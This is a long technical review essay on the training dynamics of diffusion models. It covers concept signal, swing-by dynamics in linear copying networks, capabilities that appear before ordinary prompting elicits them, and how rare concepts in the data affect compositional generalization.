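The number $a$ depends on the difference between the two signals. When it is above 1, size approaches its target quickly and color slowly. If color has the stronger signal, the two concepts swap roles. (The published formula assigns the moving target to the concept with the stronger signal, which contradicts the accompanying text. The version here follows the text.)

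As an illustration, take $a=2$ and $\hat t=5$ and start at the large red corner.

| Time | Color (0 = red, 1 = blue) | Size (0 = large, 1 = small) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

By time 2 the path has almost reached the small red corner. It then turns right, toward small blue.

The equation's paths resemble the measured ones well, but the equation only describes them. It isn't derived from the network and contains no weights, images or training data. Its path detours because the formula starts with a biased target, and turns because the target moves at a time $\hat t$ that the researchers choose. A real explanation would predict $\hat t$ from the concept signals before training begins. The equation also always ends at the correct corner, so it can't represent runs that never reach that corner. Park and colleagues model training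 with masked prompts using a related equation in which the final target itself shifts.

### When the signal is not in the pixels

Experimenters can easily control concept signal when they write the program that draws the images, but they can't do this with photographs. In a test on celebrity portraits, Park and colleagues held out smiling women from training and found that the model's images of them at first resembled women who were not smiling. This fits the theory if gender has a stronger signal than smiling. Park and colleagues expected this, but they describe the signal as intractable to compute, so the result is only a loose test of the theory.

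Large image generators raise another problem, because most of them don't compute their loss on pixels. An encoder $E$ first compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise from that. The argument from squared error then applies to changes in the code, and the natural replacement for concept signal is

$$\left|\frac{\partial E(G(z))}{\partial z_i}\right|.$$

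An encoder can shrink a large change in pixels or amplify a small one, so two models trained on the same pictures could learn concepts in a different order. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion transformer on the cube of shapes, sizes and colors with two types of encoder. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose gradually with one encoder and more abruptly with the other, although the pixel signals were the same and final accuracy was similar. They grouped their results by concept distance, so the curves don't show whether the order of learning also changed.

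Color could lose much of its advantage in latent codes that retain little color information. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual latent codes with features from DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. The DINOv3 features separated different kinds of object that the usual codes mixed together, and a diffusion model trained faster on a code built around those features. But images reconstructed from the DINOv3 features alone lost color and fine detail, so Shi and colleagues added a second encoder to restore them. Without that encoder, a change from red to blue would presumably produce a weak signal, even though it alters every pixel of an object.

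The visual strength of abstract concepts is even harder to measure. In "an astronaut riding a horse", the effect of "riding" on the pixels depends on the rider, the animal and the viewpoint. Measuring it would require averaging over many scenes, and the result might depend more on those scenes than on riding. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often relational or hierarchical, unlike the ones they studied. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* reports that a U-Net trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, learned textures before the overall structure of objects. That order is compatible with a weak signal for structure, but also with the study's own explanation that deeper rules take more data to detect.

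It may be possible to measure concept signal through the loss instead of the image. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does something similar for language models. Its measure, Concept Energy, uses the geometry of the loss gradient to track when training engages with a particular concept. In two models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this engagement came before a probe could read the concept from the model's internal state on most of 12 language tasks. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Concept Energy also wouldn't fully replace concept signal, because it requires a model that is already learning, while an experimenter can calculate concept signal from the data before training starts.

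## Why progress on unseen combinations can reverse during training

While Park and colleagues built the detour into their equation, Yang and colleagues looked for one that gradient descent produces by itself. They replaced image generation with a task simple enough to solve with calculus. In this task, a network's error on an unseen combination can fall, rise and fall again while its training error only falls, a pattern they call *swing-by dynamics*.

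### Learning to copy points

In the *structured identity mapping* task, a network has to return its input, a point in $d$-dimensional space, unchanged. The training points come from $s$ Gaussian clouds, one centered on each of the first $s$ axes. Cloud $p$ is centered at distance $\mu_p$ from the origin, and every cloud has spread $\sigma_i$ along axis $i$. The test point is the sum of the centers. For example, with two concepts and $\mu=(1,2)$, the clouds are centered at $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the test point is $(1,2)$.

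The input represents the condition, and the output represents the concept values that a probe would measure in the generated image. A perfect generator produces an image that matches the condition, so its output equals its input.

| Copying task | Image experiments |
|---|---|
| Cloud at the origin (optional) | Large red circle |
| Cloud on axis $p$ | A combination that differs from it in one concept |
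| Distance $\mu_p$ | Concept signal |
| Spread $\sigma_p$ | Variety within a concept value, such as shades of red |
| Test point | Held-out combination, such as the small blue circle |
| Remaining axes | Properties that vary freely, such as position |

The last row is a loose match because an object's position varies from image to image, while the training points do not vary along the remaining axes.

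### One layer gives the order but no reversal

The simplest network multiplies its input by a matrix, $f(x)=Wx$. The weight $w_{k,i}$ sets how much of input $i$ goes into output $k$, so perfect copying requires ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

How fast the network learns direction $k$ depends on the average squared value of coordinate $k$ in the training data. That average is $\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2$ in the direction's own cloud and $\sigma_k^2$ in the other $s-1$ clouds. Averaging over all the clouds gives

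$$a_k=\sigma_k^2+\frac{\mu_k^2}{s}.$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight then follows

$$\frac{dw_{k,i}}{dt}=-a_i\big(w_{k,i}-\mathbf 1[k=i]\big).$$

Diagonal weights approach 1 and the others approach 0, all exponentially. If the starting weights are negligible, output $k$ at the test point is

$$f_k(t)=\big(1-e^{-a_kt}\big)\,\mu_k.$$

If $\mu=(1,2)$ and the spread is 0.05 in both directions, then $a_1\approx0.50$ and $a_2\approx2.00$, so doubling the distance makes learning about four times as fast. At $t=1$ the network has learned 39.5% of the first direction and 86.5% of the second. Its output is about $(0.4, 1.7)$, so the path bends toward the cloud with the stronger signal, as the image model's path does.

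The formula also explains why learning slows down. The first output covers 39.5% of the distance to its target in the first unit of time, 24% in the second and 14% in the third.

More spread also speeds up learning, and Yang and colleagues showed that enough of it can reverse the order. But they used the same two distances, and according to the formula, the weaker direction then catches up only when its spread reaches about 1.2. The cloud around $(0,2)$ has the same spread along the first axis, so by then the test point $(1,2)$ is less than one standard deviation from the cloud's center and no longer outside the training data.

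The one-layer network cannot reproduce this reversal in progress. When its weights start small, each output moves only toward its target, unaffected by the others. Each output also moves fastest at the start, so the network cannot explain why unseen combinations appear late and suddenly.

### Two layers and a helpful mistake

Yang and colleagues therefore studied a network with two layers that share their weights, $f(x)=UU^\top x$. It can compute nothing that a single matrix cannot, but gradient descent now adjusts $U$, and this couples the entries of $W=UU^\top$. For two concepts, their equations become

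$$\frac{dw_{kk}}{dt}=2a_k\,w_{kk}(1-w_{kk})-(a_1+a_2)\,w_{12}^2,$$

$$\frac{dw_{12}}{dt}=w_{12}\Big[(a_1+a_2)-\tfrac12(3a_1+a_2)\,w_{11}-\tfrac12(a_1+3a_2)\,w_{22}\Big].$$

If all the weights start close to zero, products of two weights are negligible at first, so every entry grows exponentially, including the off-diagonal $w_{12}$, which should end at zero. With $a_1=0.5$ and $a_2=2$, the growth rates are 4 for $w_{22}$, 2.5 for $w_{12}$ and 1 for $w_{11}$.

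The entry for the stronger concept, $w_{22}$, becomes large first. As it approaches 1, the square bracket in the second equation approaches $(a_1-a_2)/2=-0.75$, so $w_{12}$ starts to shrink. Meanwhile, $w_{11}$ keeps growing until it reaches 1, and $w_{12}$ restrains its growth less as $w_{12}$ shrinks.

Solving the equations numerically from $w_{11}=w_{22}=0.01$ and $w_{12}=0.008$ gives these values:

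| Time | $w_{22}$ | $w_{12}$ | $w_{11}$ | First output at the test point (target 1) | Squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.24 |
| 1.75 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

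The test error falls to 0.66, rises to 0.75 and then falls to nearly zero. The cause is $w_{12}$, which adds some of the second input to the first output. This is an error for the training point $(0,2)$, where the first output should be 0, but it helps at the test point $(1,2)$, where the first output should be 1. Training then reduces the contribution from $w_{12}$ faster than the contribution from $w_{11}$ grows, so the first output at the test point drops from 0.19 to 0.13.

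In the image experiment, the equivalent would be a network that makes circles slightly bluer whenever the condition specifies a small size. Every small circle in training is red, so the training loss penalizes the extra blue. But when the condition specifies a small blue circle, the extra blue looks like progress, which Yang and colleagues call an "illusion of generalizing".

The illusion depends on the starting sign of $w_{12}$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative when the starting weights are random. If it is negative, the leak pushes the first output away from its target and brings no early gain.

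The two-layer network also produces a late jump. The entry $w_{11}$ stays below 0.1 until after $t=3$, then climbs along an S-shaped curve. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) had reported the same kind of curve in deep linear networks, which stack several matrices without any nonlinear step. The paper showed that smaller starting weights lengthen the wait relative to the climb, so a jump can be arbitrarily sharp even though nothing random happens at that moment.

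Saxe and colleagues also found a precursor of the swing-by. They trained a network on the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learned the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish, and in between it increasingly predicted that salmon can fly. Gradient descent reduces the total error, so the error on an individual fact can rise for a time. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in a one-layer network. In their theory, each distinction develops independently and the wrong prediction is about an animal in the training data, whereas Yang and colleagues' swing-by concerns an unseen combination and arises because the directions interfere with one another.

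With more than two concepts, the cycle of growth and suppression can repeat. Yang and colleagues show test error falling three separate times with three concepts and four times with four. They had to choose the signal strengths carefully and search for suitable random seeds to get these curves, so repeated reversals are possible but probably uncommon.

### Depth, dimension and getting stuck

Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the task, with 5,000 points per cloud. The output of a four-layer linear network first moved toward the test point, then turned toward the cloud with the stronger signal, and finally turned back. This detour was large with two-dimensional inputs. With 64-dimensional inputs it was small and only slowed the fall in test error for a while. Two-layer networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, learned the concepts in the same order as the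 linear ones.

Dimension has an effect partly because it determines how many outputs should stay at zero. With two concepts and 64 dimensions, 62 outputs should stay at zero, and a leak into any of them, positive or negative, raises the test error. The starting weights also contribute. If the entries of $U$ are random, each diagonal entry of $W$ is a sum of squares, while each off-diagonal entry is a sum of positive and negative products that partly cancel. A typical off-diagonal entry is smaller than a diagonal one by a factor of about $\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the width of the hidden layer. Wide networks therefore start with relatively weak leaks, since this factor is 8 for a width of 64 but only 1.4 for a width of 2.

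A strong leak can cause a lasting error. In the equation for $w_{11}$, the term $-(a_1+a_2)w_{12}^2$ reduces $w_{11}$. If $w_{12}$ starts too large, or the signals are too similar for $w_{22}$ to suppress $w_{12}$ in time, $w_{11}$ can fall to nearly zero before it has begun to grow. Yang and colleagues show a run with three concepts, at distances 0.7, 1.7 and 3, in which the entry for the weakest concept collapsed this way. The output settled on a point that combined only the other two concepts, and the test error never reached zero.

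They conclude that the suppressed entry never grows, which may be too strong. Wang and Pehlevan analyzed a closely related two-layer network and found that solutions with a missing direction are saddle points. A network eventually leaves a saddle point unless it sits exactly on it, so the failure may be a very long delay. In practice the difference may not matter, because training runs are finite. Park and colleagues' image model still got two unseen combinations wrong after 80,000 steps. It could be stuck in a similar way, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

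### The test with colored circles

To check the prediction on images, Yang and colleagues returned to the experiment with colored circles, again holding out small blue ones. Large circles were 70% as wide as the image, and small ones 30%. The researchers varied the difference between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7 on the color scale.

The path for the small blue circle took the same detour, and the squared error of the classifier's readings fell, rose and fell again. Movement along the path also slowed roughly exponentially, as the one-layer formula predicts.

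This is good evidence that the error can reverse in a real diffusion model, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the size entry leaks into the color of the circle. The classifier alone could also make the error rise. If it outputs 0.5 for both size and color on an early, blurry image, the squared distance to the target $(1,1)$ is 0.5. When the model learns to draw a clear small red circle, the output becomes correct for size and wrong for color, and the squared distance rises to 1, even though the model has learned something and no leak has occurred. A more direct test would change only the size entry of the condition early in training and measure the hue of the circle.

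### Double descent and grokking

The curve looks like *epoch-wise double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training. Researchers usually induce this by giving some training examples wrong labels. The double descent disappeared when Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues removed the wrong labels from one such experiment (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026). In the linear model of *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), the effect occurs only when label noise exceeds a threshold.

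The copying task has no wrong labels, because the correct output is always the input. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the network cannot fit chance patterns in a small sample. The error rises only because the test point lies away from the training clouds. Yang and colleagues checked this by deleting every training point near the test point, and the path hardly changed.

The two phenomena may still share a contributing cause. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites analyses of linear models in which double descent arises because the network learns some features faster than others. The swing-by also requires unequal learning speeds.

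*Grokking* is a different kind of delay, in which a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data while its test accuracy stays near chance, and generalizes only much later. The swing-by happens before the network has fitted its training data. In the numerical example, the test error rises while $w_{11}$ is still below 0.1, so the network also fails to copy the training point $(1,0)$.

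A linear network can't grok the copying task, because a linear map sends a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs. Once the network copies $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ correctly, it must also copy $(1,2)$ correctly. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that linear models can grok a regression problem with more weights than the training data can determine, if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. In the copying task, by contrast, the cloud centers determine every weight that affects the test point.

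Yang and colleagues' theory of the reversal requires small starting weights, whereas *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that producing grokking outside its original setting of small algorithmic tasks has required greatly inflated ones.

The distinction matters for deciding when to stop training. During grokking, flat test accuracy can hide progress. Chou and colleagues found that between about 5% and 50% of the improvement in the network's internal representation, measured on test data, came before accuracy began to rise. During a swing-by, the early fall in test error partly reflects a mistake that training will later remove. A rule that stops training as soon as test error rises would stop just before the network learns the weaker concept. The rule would be right if the decline in performance were permanent, but an early peak in accuracy,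 which some models show when they learn to count objects, is not enough to tell whether the decline is permanent or temporary.

### What copying leaves out

In the linear theory, a model can handle unseen combinations as soon as its training error reaches zero. This guarantee rules out grokking, but it is also the theory's main weakness, because whether a model can handle an unseen combination is the central question in the image experiments. The theory can explain how a model reaches generalization but not why it generalizes. An image model lacks this guarantee because it can use the color entry for large circles and ignore it for small ones. No linear map can do this, so the linear theory has no equivalent of concept memorization that persists after the model has fitted its training data.

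For the same reason, the theory doesn't fully explain why networks learn combinations in order of concept distance. Okawa and colleagues' network could make large triangles blue about 20 epochs before it could make small ones blue. In the one-layer copying network, the color output depends only on the color input, so the network learns blue at the same time for every combination. Yang and colleagues did find that networks copied a combination of several concepts only after the simpler combinations it contains. But they measured the summed squared error, and each additional concept adds another error to the sum, so a purely diagonal $W$ produces this order automatically.

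Their ReLU networks are more informative because they aren't constrained to map a sum of inputs to the sum of the corresponding outputs. Yet they also learned to copy the unseen combinations, which real diffusion models often fail to generate. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that ordinary conditional diffusion models "fundamentally struggle" when the target combination lies outside their training distributions. That study combined conditions only during sampling, so its result doesn't contradict the toy experiments, but it suggests that copying unseen combinations is easier than generating them.

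The task also doesn't require the network to produce an image. Each concept has its own direction from the start, and the network only has to pass the values through. At every noise level, an image model has to turn the value for "blue" into pixels whose position changes from image to image.

Copying is nevertheless closer to denoising than it may seem. Wang and Pehlevan showed that for a linear network the denoising loss at noise level $\sigma$ is exactly

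$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx+b-x\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\sigma$ now stands for the strength of the noise. The first term is the copying error, and the second penalizes large weights. In their two-layer version, off-diagonal entries also rise and then fall.

But the derivation is for a network that copies images, whereas the input in Yang and colleagues' task represents the condition. The directions in the derivation are patterns of variation across whole images, such as the overall shape of a face, and need not match concepts such as size or color. The derivation therefore shows that such leaks can arise when a network learns to denoise, but not that they connect the size entry of a condition to the color of the circle.

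## Abilities that exist before prompting brings them out

The image model still draws the wrong circle on request for some time after the path of the small blue circle turns toward the correct corner. Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already draw the right one by then, but that the ordinary condition did not bring out this ability. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and requested the small blue circle from each in other ways.

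### Three ways to request a small blue circle

The training data had weak color contrast, with blues centered on (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). An ordinary prompt for the held-out circle specifies a small size and this typical blue.

*Exaggerated prompting*, which Park and colleagues call overprompting, means asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. They tried five settings, from the ordinary (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), so the gap between the blue and red intensities grew from 0.2 to 0.9. At each checkpoint they reported the best accuracy among the five.

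The *latent intervention* acts one step later, after a few small layers have turned the condition into a vector $e$, the embedding. Let $u$ be the embedding of a condition with the extreme blue (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Projecting $e$ onto $u$ gives the part of $e$ that points in the blue direction:

$$e_{\text{blue}}=\frac{e\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u.$$

The same procedure with the embedding of a large circle gives $e_{\text{large}}$. The network then draws from

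$$e'=e+\alpha\,e_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,e_{\text{large}}$$

instead of $e$, with all its weights unchanged. Park and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 4 and four of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. If the two directions don't overlap, $\alpha=4$ makes the blue part five times as large and $\beta=1$ removes the "large" part entirely.

| Request | Settings tried | Result over five runs |
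|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition | 1 | Near 100% from about 8,000 steps in some runs; other runs fail |
| Exaggerated color | 5 | Works in all runs from about 6,000 steps |
| Latent intervention | 16 | Works in all runs from about 6,000 steps |

Picking the best of several settings inflates the scores a little. If each accuracy comes from 32 images and the true rate is 50% at all five settings, the best of the five will average about 60%. That bias is far too small to explain a rise to nearly 100%.

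Besides their 2,000-step lead, both interventions started to work at about the same time in every run, close to the sudden turn, while ordinary prompting gave very different results from one random seed to the next. This makes sense because whether a run responds correctly to the held-out condition depends on side effects of learning the other three combinations, which can differ between seeds.

Classifier-free guidance helped only after the same transition. The turn in the path remained at every guidance strength that Park and colleagues tested.

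Another experiment tested exaggerated prompting on shape and color, holding out blue triangles and masking the word "red" in half of the conditions for red triangles. Exaggerated prompting reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, whereas ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. On celebrity portraits, a latent intervention generated women wearing hats, a held-out combination that ordinary prompting never produced.

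### Swapping in the finished embedding layers

If the model can draw small blue circles at 6,000 steps, something must stop the ordinary condition from producing them. Park and colleagues suspected the embedding layers. To test this, they replaced the embedding layers in earlier checkpoints with those from the final checkpoint, left the rest of the network (the U-Net) unchanged, and gave the model the ordinary condition.

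In some of the five runs, the patched model began to draw small blue circles at about the time the other interventions started to work. In those runs, the U-Net could evidently already turn a suitable embedding into the right image, but the embedding module did not yet produce one from an ordinary request. Park and colleagues conclude that the second phase of learning mainly aligns the input with representations the network already has.

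In the other runs, patching did not bring the ability out this early. The main text limits the conclusion to runs whose final model responds to ordinary prompting. This is reasonable because embedding layers that never learned to handle the request can't help an earlier checkpoint. The appendix makes only the more cautious claim that the two parts of the network "might" have separate roles in some runs. That claim is better supported, since there were five runs and their results were mixed.

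A more direct test would be to freeze the U-Net at 6,000 steps and continue training only the embedding layers on the original three combinations. If the second phase only aligns the embeddings with the U-Net, ordinary prompting should start to work in the runs where it does when the whole model is trained. Putting early embedding layers into the final U-Net should make it fail again.

### Competence and performance

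Park and colleagues describe the gap using a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, which is having an ability, and *performance*, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who speaks only one language all day is still competent in the other. They cite an example from language models: on several BIG-Bench tasks, models did poorly until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

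From this they hypothesize that generative models in general learn hidden capabilities "suddenly and consistently during training", and that ordinary prompting may not elicit them. They also suggest that learning a concept is a phase transition, an abrupt change in what the model can do, but that the delay before ordinary prompting works can be arbitrarily long.

The experiments support some parts of this claim better than others. In *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, an earlier workshop version, Park, Okawa and colleagues wrote that the capability comes "long before" the behavior. Where both appear, the capability was measured about 2,000 steps earlier in a run of 20,000. The longer delays come from runs in which ordinary prompting never worked, and nobody knows whether it would have worked with more training.

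An output obtained under an intervention doesn't show how the network computed it, so the comparison with a bilingual person may also be wrong to suggest that the ability is complete and merely unused. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), a study of a reasoning network, distinguishes between what a model produces, what a decoder can read from its internal state, and the computation that causes its output. The first two do not determine the third. In the diffusion model, the intervention might activate the computation that ordinary prompting uses later, or a different one that produces the same picture.

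### Could the intervention supply the answer?

Park and colleagues define a capability by what the model can produce, regardless of how anyone prompts it. Taken literally, this definition makes capabilities very easy to find. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class if it receives the right prompt. They build the prompt, a sequence of freely chosen vectors, from samples of the function's inputs and outputs, so the network only interpolates between outputs supplied in the prompt.

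*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) reports a similar result for embedding layers. Zhong and Andreas froze the middle of a randomly initialized transformer and trained only the layers that encode its inputs and decode its outputs. The model reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including ten-digit addition. They conclude that some such abilities are present before training. By the same standard, an untrained transformer would have a hidden capability for addition.

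The interventions on the diffusion model have much less freedom. Choosing the best of 16 settings conveys at most four bits, and choosing the best of five conveys about 2.3. The blue direction comes from the model's own embedding layers, and none of the methods uses a picture of a small blue circle. Even the trained embedding layers of Zhong and Andreas could not supply every ability. With them, the random network memorized only 5% of arbitrary associations, compared with 80% for a fully trained network.

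More importantly, the same interventions fail at earlier checkpoints. If a stronger blue were enough to produce a small blue circle from any network, it would work as well at 3,000 steps as at 6,000. Patching also depends on the checkpoint. The final embedding layers contain everything they learned later in training, yet in the runs where patching works, it works only once the U-Net has reached a certain stage. So the U-Net must contribute something it lacked earlier.

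### Could it amplify a weak response?

Early failure is also consistent with gradual learning. The model's response to the color entry for small circles could already be present at 6,000 steps but be too weak to turn the circle blue without exaggeration. Exaggeration would then amplify a partly learned ability.

Suppose this response doubles every 920 steps and becomes strong enough for ordinary prompting at 8,000. The most exaggerated condition has 4.5 times the usual gap between blue and red. If the effect on the image grows in proportion, this condition fails until about 6,000 steps and then starts to work, as in the experiment, without a separate hidden ability appearing at that point. Exponential growth is plausible here, since weights in the two-layer copying network grow this way at first. In runs where ordinary prompting never works, the response would level off just below the required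 strength.

On this account, the agreement between the two interventions is also less impressive than it looks. Both use the same extreme blue, and their largest settings are similar in strength: one multiplies the color gap by 4.5, and the other multiplies the blue part of the embedding by five. So they might well cross the same threshold at about the same time.

Park and colleagues use their guidance experiment to argue that the ability doesn't develop gradually. They reason that if it did, stronger guidance should smooth away the sharp turn, and it didn't. But guidance exaggerates the size along with the color. When the model still responds to the full condition with a small red circle, guidance will probably make it draw a clearer small red circle. A test that strengthens only the color would be more informative.

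They could run one with the data they already have by plotting each exaggerated setting separately instead of reporting the best of the five. With gradual growth as above, the settings would start to work one after another:

| Gap between blue and red in the condition | Strength relative to the ordinary condition | Predicted start (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 8,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7,460 |
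| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6,780 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 6,330 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 6,000 |

If the ability appears suddenly at 6,000 steps, the stronger settings should all start working at the same time, and even larger exaggerations should not work any earlier. But a failure at extreme values would be hard to interpret, because Sethi and colleagues found that diffusion models often break down when a condition is outside the training range.

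Under either account, a model that fails on the ordinary request can draw the circle after a small change to its input, so the choice between them mainly affects the claim of a phase transition.

### Other controls

An intervention can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason, by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions push a network's internal states outside their normal range, which can activate such pathways. In the paper's simplest example, the normal states fill a disk of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disk, at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the center.

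Making the blue part of an embedding five times as large may well take the model outside its normal conditions. Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. The finding that the model can produce the image would still hold, but the inference that ordinary prompting later uses the same pathway would not. Comparing the altered embeddings with those of ordinary conditions would show how unusual they are, and comparing the U-Net's internal states in successful cases would help to show whether both routes lead to the same computation. Some departure from normal is unavoidable, because the ordinary condition for a small blue circle does not appear in training either.

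It would also help to add a random direction of the same length, which should not turn the circle blue, and to check that the blue direction does not change the circle's position. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) shows why such checks matter. It tested whether a network used a particular variable by swapping internal states between inputs, but the swap was not selective enough. The paper treats this as a limit of the test and draws no conclusion about whether the variable was absent.

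Accuracy on large blue circles at the same checkpoints is another useful comparison. If the model cannot draw any blue circle until shortly before 6,000 steps, it fails early on because it does not learn blue in general until the transition. If it has already drawn large blue circles reliably for thousands of steps, something more specific to the new combination must change at the transition.

### Later experiments with steering

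The closest follow-up is *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* by Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025). They trained diffusion models on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There were three possible shapes and three colors, and the two shapes in a picture always differed in color, which gave 54 combinations. They then tried to generate a target combination by prompting or by *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during sampling.

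In one experiment's training data, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. The model then had to separate the two properties, for example by drawing a blue triangle at the back. Prompting failed to separate them reliably, while steering reached moderately high accuracy. Steering worked better on the output of the text encoder than in the narrowest layer of the U-Net. When the training data included every combination, steering the text encoding was over 90% accurate, about as good as prompting. Steering the U-Net, however, became less accurate as the target differed from the starting prompt in more concepts. An intervention may therefore fail simply because researchers applied it in the wrong place.

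These results agree with the idea that prompting understates what a diffusion model can do, but they are more open to the objection that the intervention itself supplies the target combination. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each steering vector to images of that combination, whereas the blue direction used by Park and colleagues required no such images. Still, even these fitted vectors gave an average accuracy below 30% when the training captions named fewer than two of the four properties. The experiment also varied the training data instead of comparing checkpoints, so it doesn't test whether the ability appears before prompting works.

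*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports similar evidence from colored digits and celebrity portraits. Its method starts from an example of the held-out combination, finds nearby peaks in the diffusion model's learned density, and combines them to guide sampling. This produced better images of the combination than sampling from the example alone or retrieving the nearest training class. Here too, the example provides some of the information. In large image generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that fixed steering vectors recover most of the improvement from fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

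None of these studies repeats the original timing experiment, so the evidence for a sudden and consistent transition still comes mainly from one group and one kind of dataset. A single clear case with two concepts is enough to show that a hidden capability can exist, but not to support a claim about generative models in general. Even the experiment with three concepts did not use interventions on the failed combinations. Park and colleagues inferred from sharp turns in their paths that the ability had emerged, but a new experiment ought to test that link rather than assume it. They also ran no tests of statistical significance, though the difference between the interventions and ordinary prompting is visible in the plotted runs.

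### Measuring a model by its prompts

Park and colleagues conclude that a low score under ordinary prompting may understate a model's competence, and that the accuracy curve does not show when the ability emerges. They suggest following the model's path through concept space instead, since the turn is visible there before the output is correct. This requires knowing the relevant concepts in advance and having a classifier for each, which is easy for colored circles and much harder for an open-ended image generator.

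*Latent Introspection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. In its experiments, models could detect that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal states. Evidence of this detection appeared in their output probabilities and intermediate layers, but not in the text they produced. Other capabilities could be hidden in the same way, though the study doesn't claim this is common.

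A successful intervention shows that a model with a low score can still produce the image under some input, but a failed one doesn't show that the ability is absent, because another method or strength might work. Park and colleagues write that no protocol can generate the desired output before the transition, but their evidence covers only exaggerated colors, shifts along two directions in the embedding, guidance and one kind of patching. A more effective method might detect the ability earlier.

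## How often a concept appears and how well it is labeled

In most of the experiments described so far, each training combination appeared many times, and its conditioning input named every concept correctly. In web datasets, by contrast, some concepts appear in millions of pictures and others in only a handful, and captions often leave out what their writers found too obvious to mention.

### From zero to 300 images

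Okawa and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by making one training combination scarce. They trained networks on datasets with between 0 and 300 large blue circles, the only blue objects in training. Then they did the same with large red triangles, the only triangles. Even 300 is small compared with the 1,250 images each of the four training combinations would have if 5,000 images were split evenly.

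About 10 large blue circles were enough for a network to learn to change color. It needed more large red triangles to learn to change shape, but Okawa and colleagues only mark that threshold on a plot and don't give a number. In both series, the network needed more examples to draw held-out combinations than trained ones, so at some frequencies it can draw a large blue circle but not a large blue triangle.

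The squared-error argument for concept signal extends to rare concepts. Suppose a share $f$ of otherwise identical circles is blue. At high noise, a network that ignores the color entry does best by predicting the average image, which costs it an extra error proportional to

$$f(1-f)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the two images. For small $f$ this is close to $f\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, so halving the number of blue circles has the same effect as halving the squared signal. A circle and a triangle of similar size overlap over much of their area, so shape probably has a weaker signal than color and should need more examples, as it did. But the same reasoning predicts that color comes before shape for the small blue triangle in the cube experiment, where it came last. Signal and frequency together still don't explain that result.

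The thresholds also depend on when training stops. Okawa and colleagues found that rare concepts take many more training steps to combine, so a network that fails with five blue circles might succeed with more training. On celebrity portraits, where women outnumbered men, their network learned to generate men later, and the delay grew with concept distance. To avoid bias against underrepresented groups, they advise developers to keep training after the model fits its training data.

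### Does a filter have to be perfect?

Developers often try to prevent harmful images by deleting similar ones from the training data. Finding every such image in a large dataset is expensive and arguably impossible. Okawa and colleagues suggest that it may be unnecessary, because a model might not learn an unwanted concept if the number of remaining examples is below the threshold for learning it.

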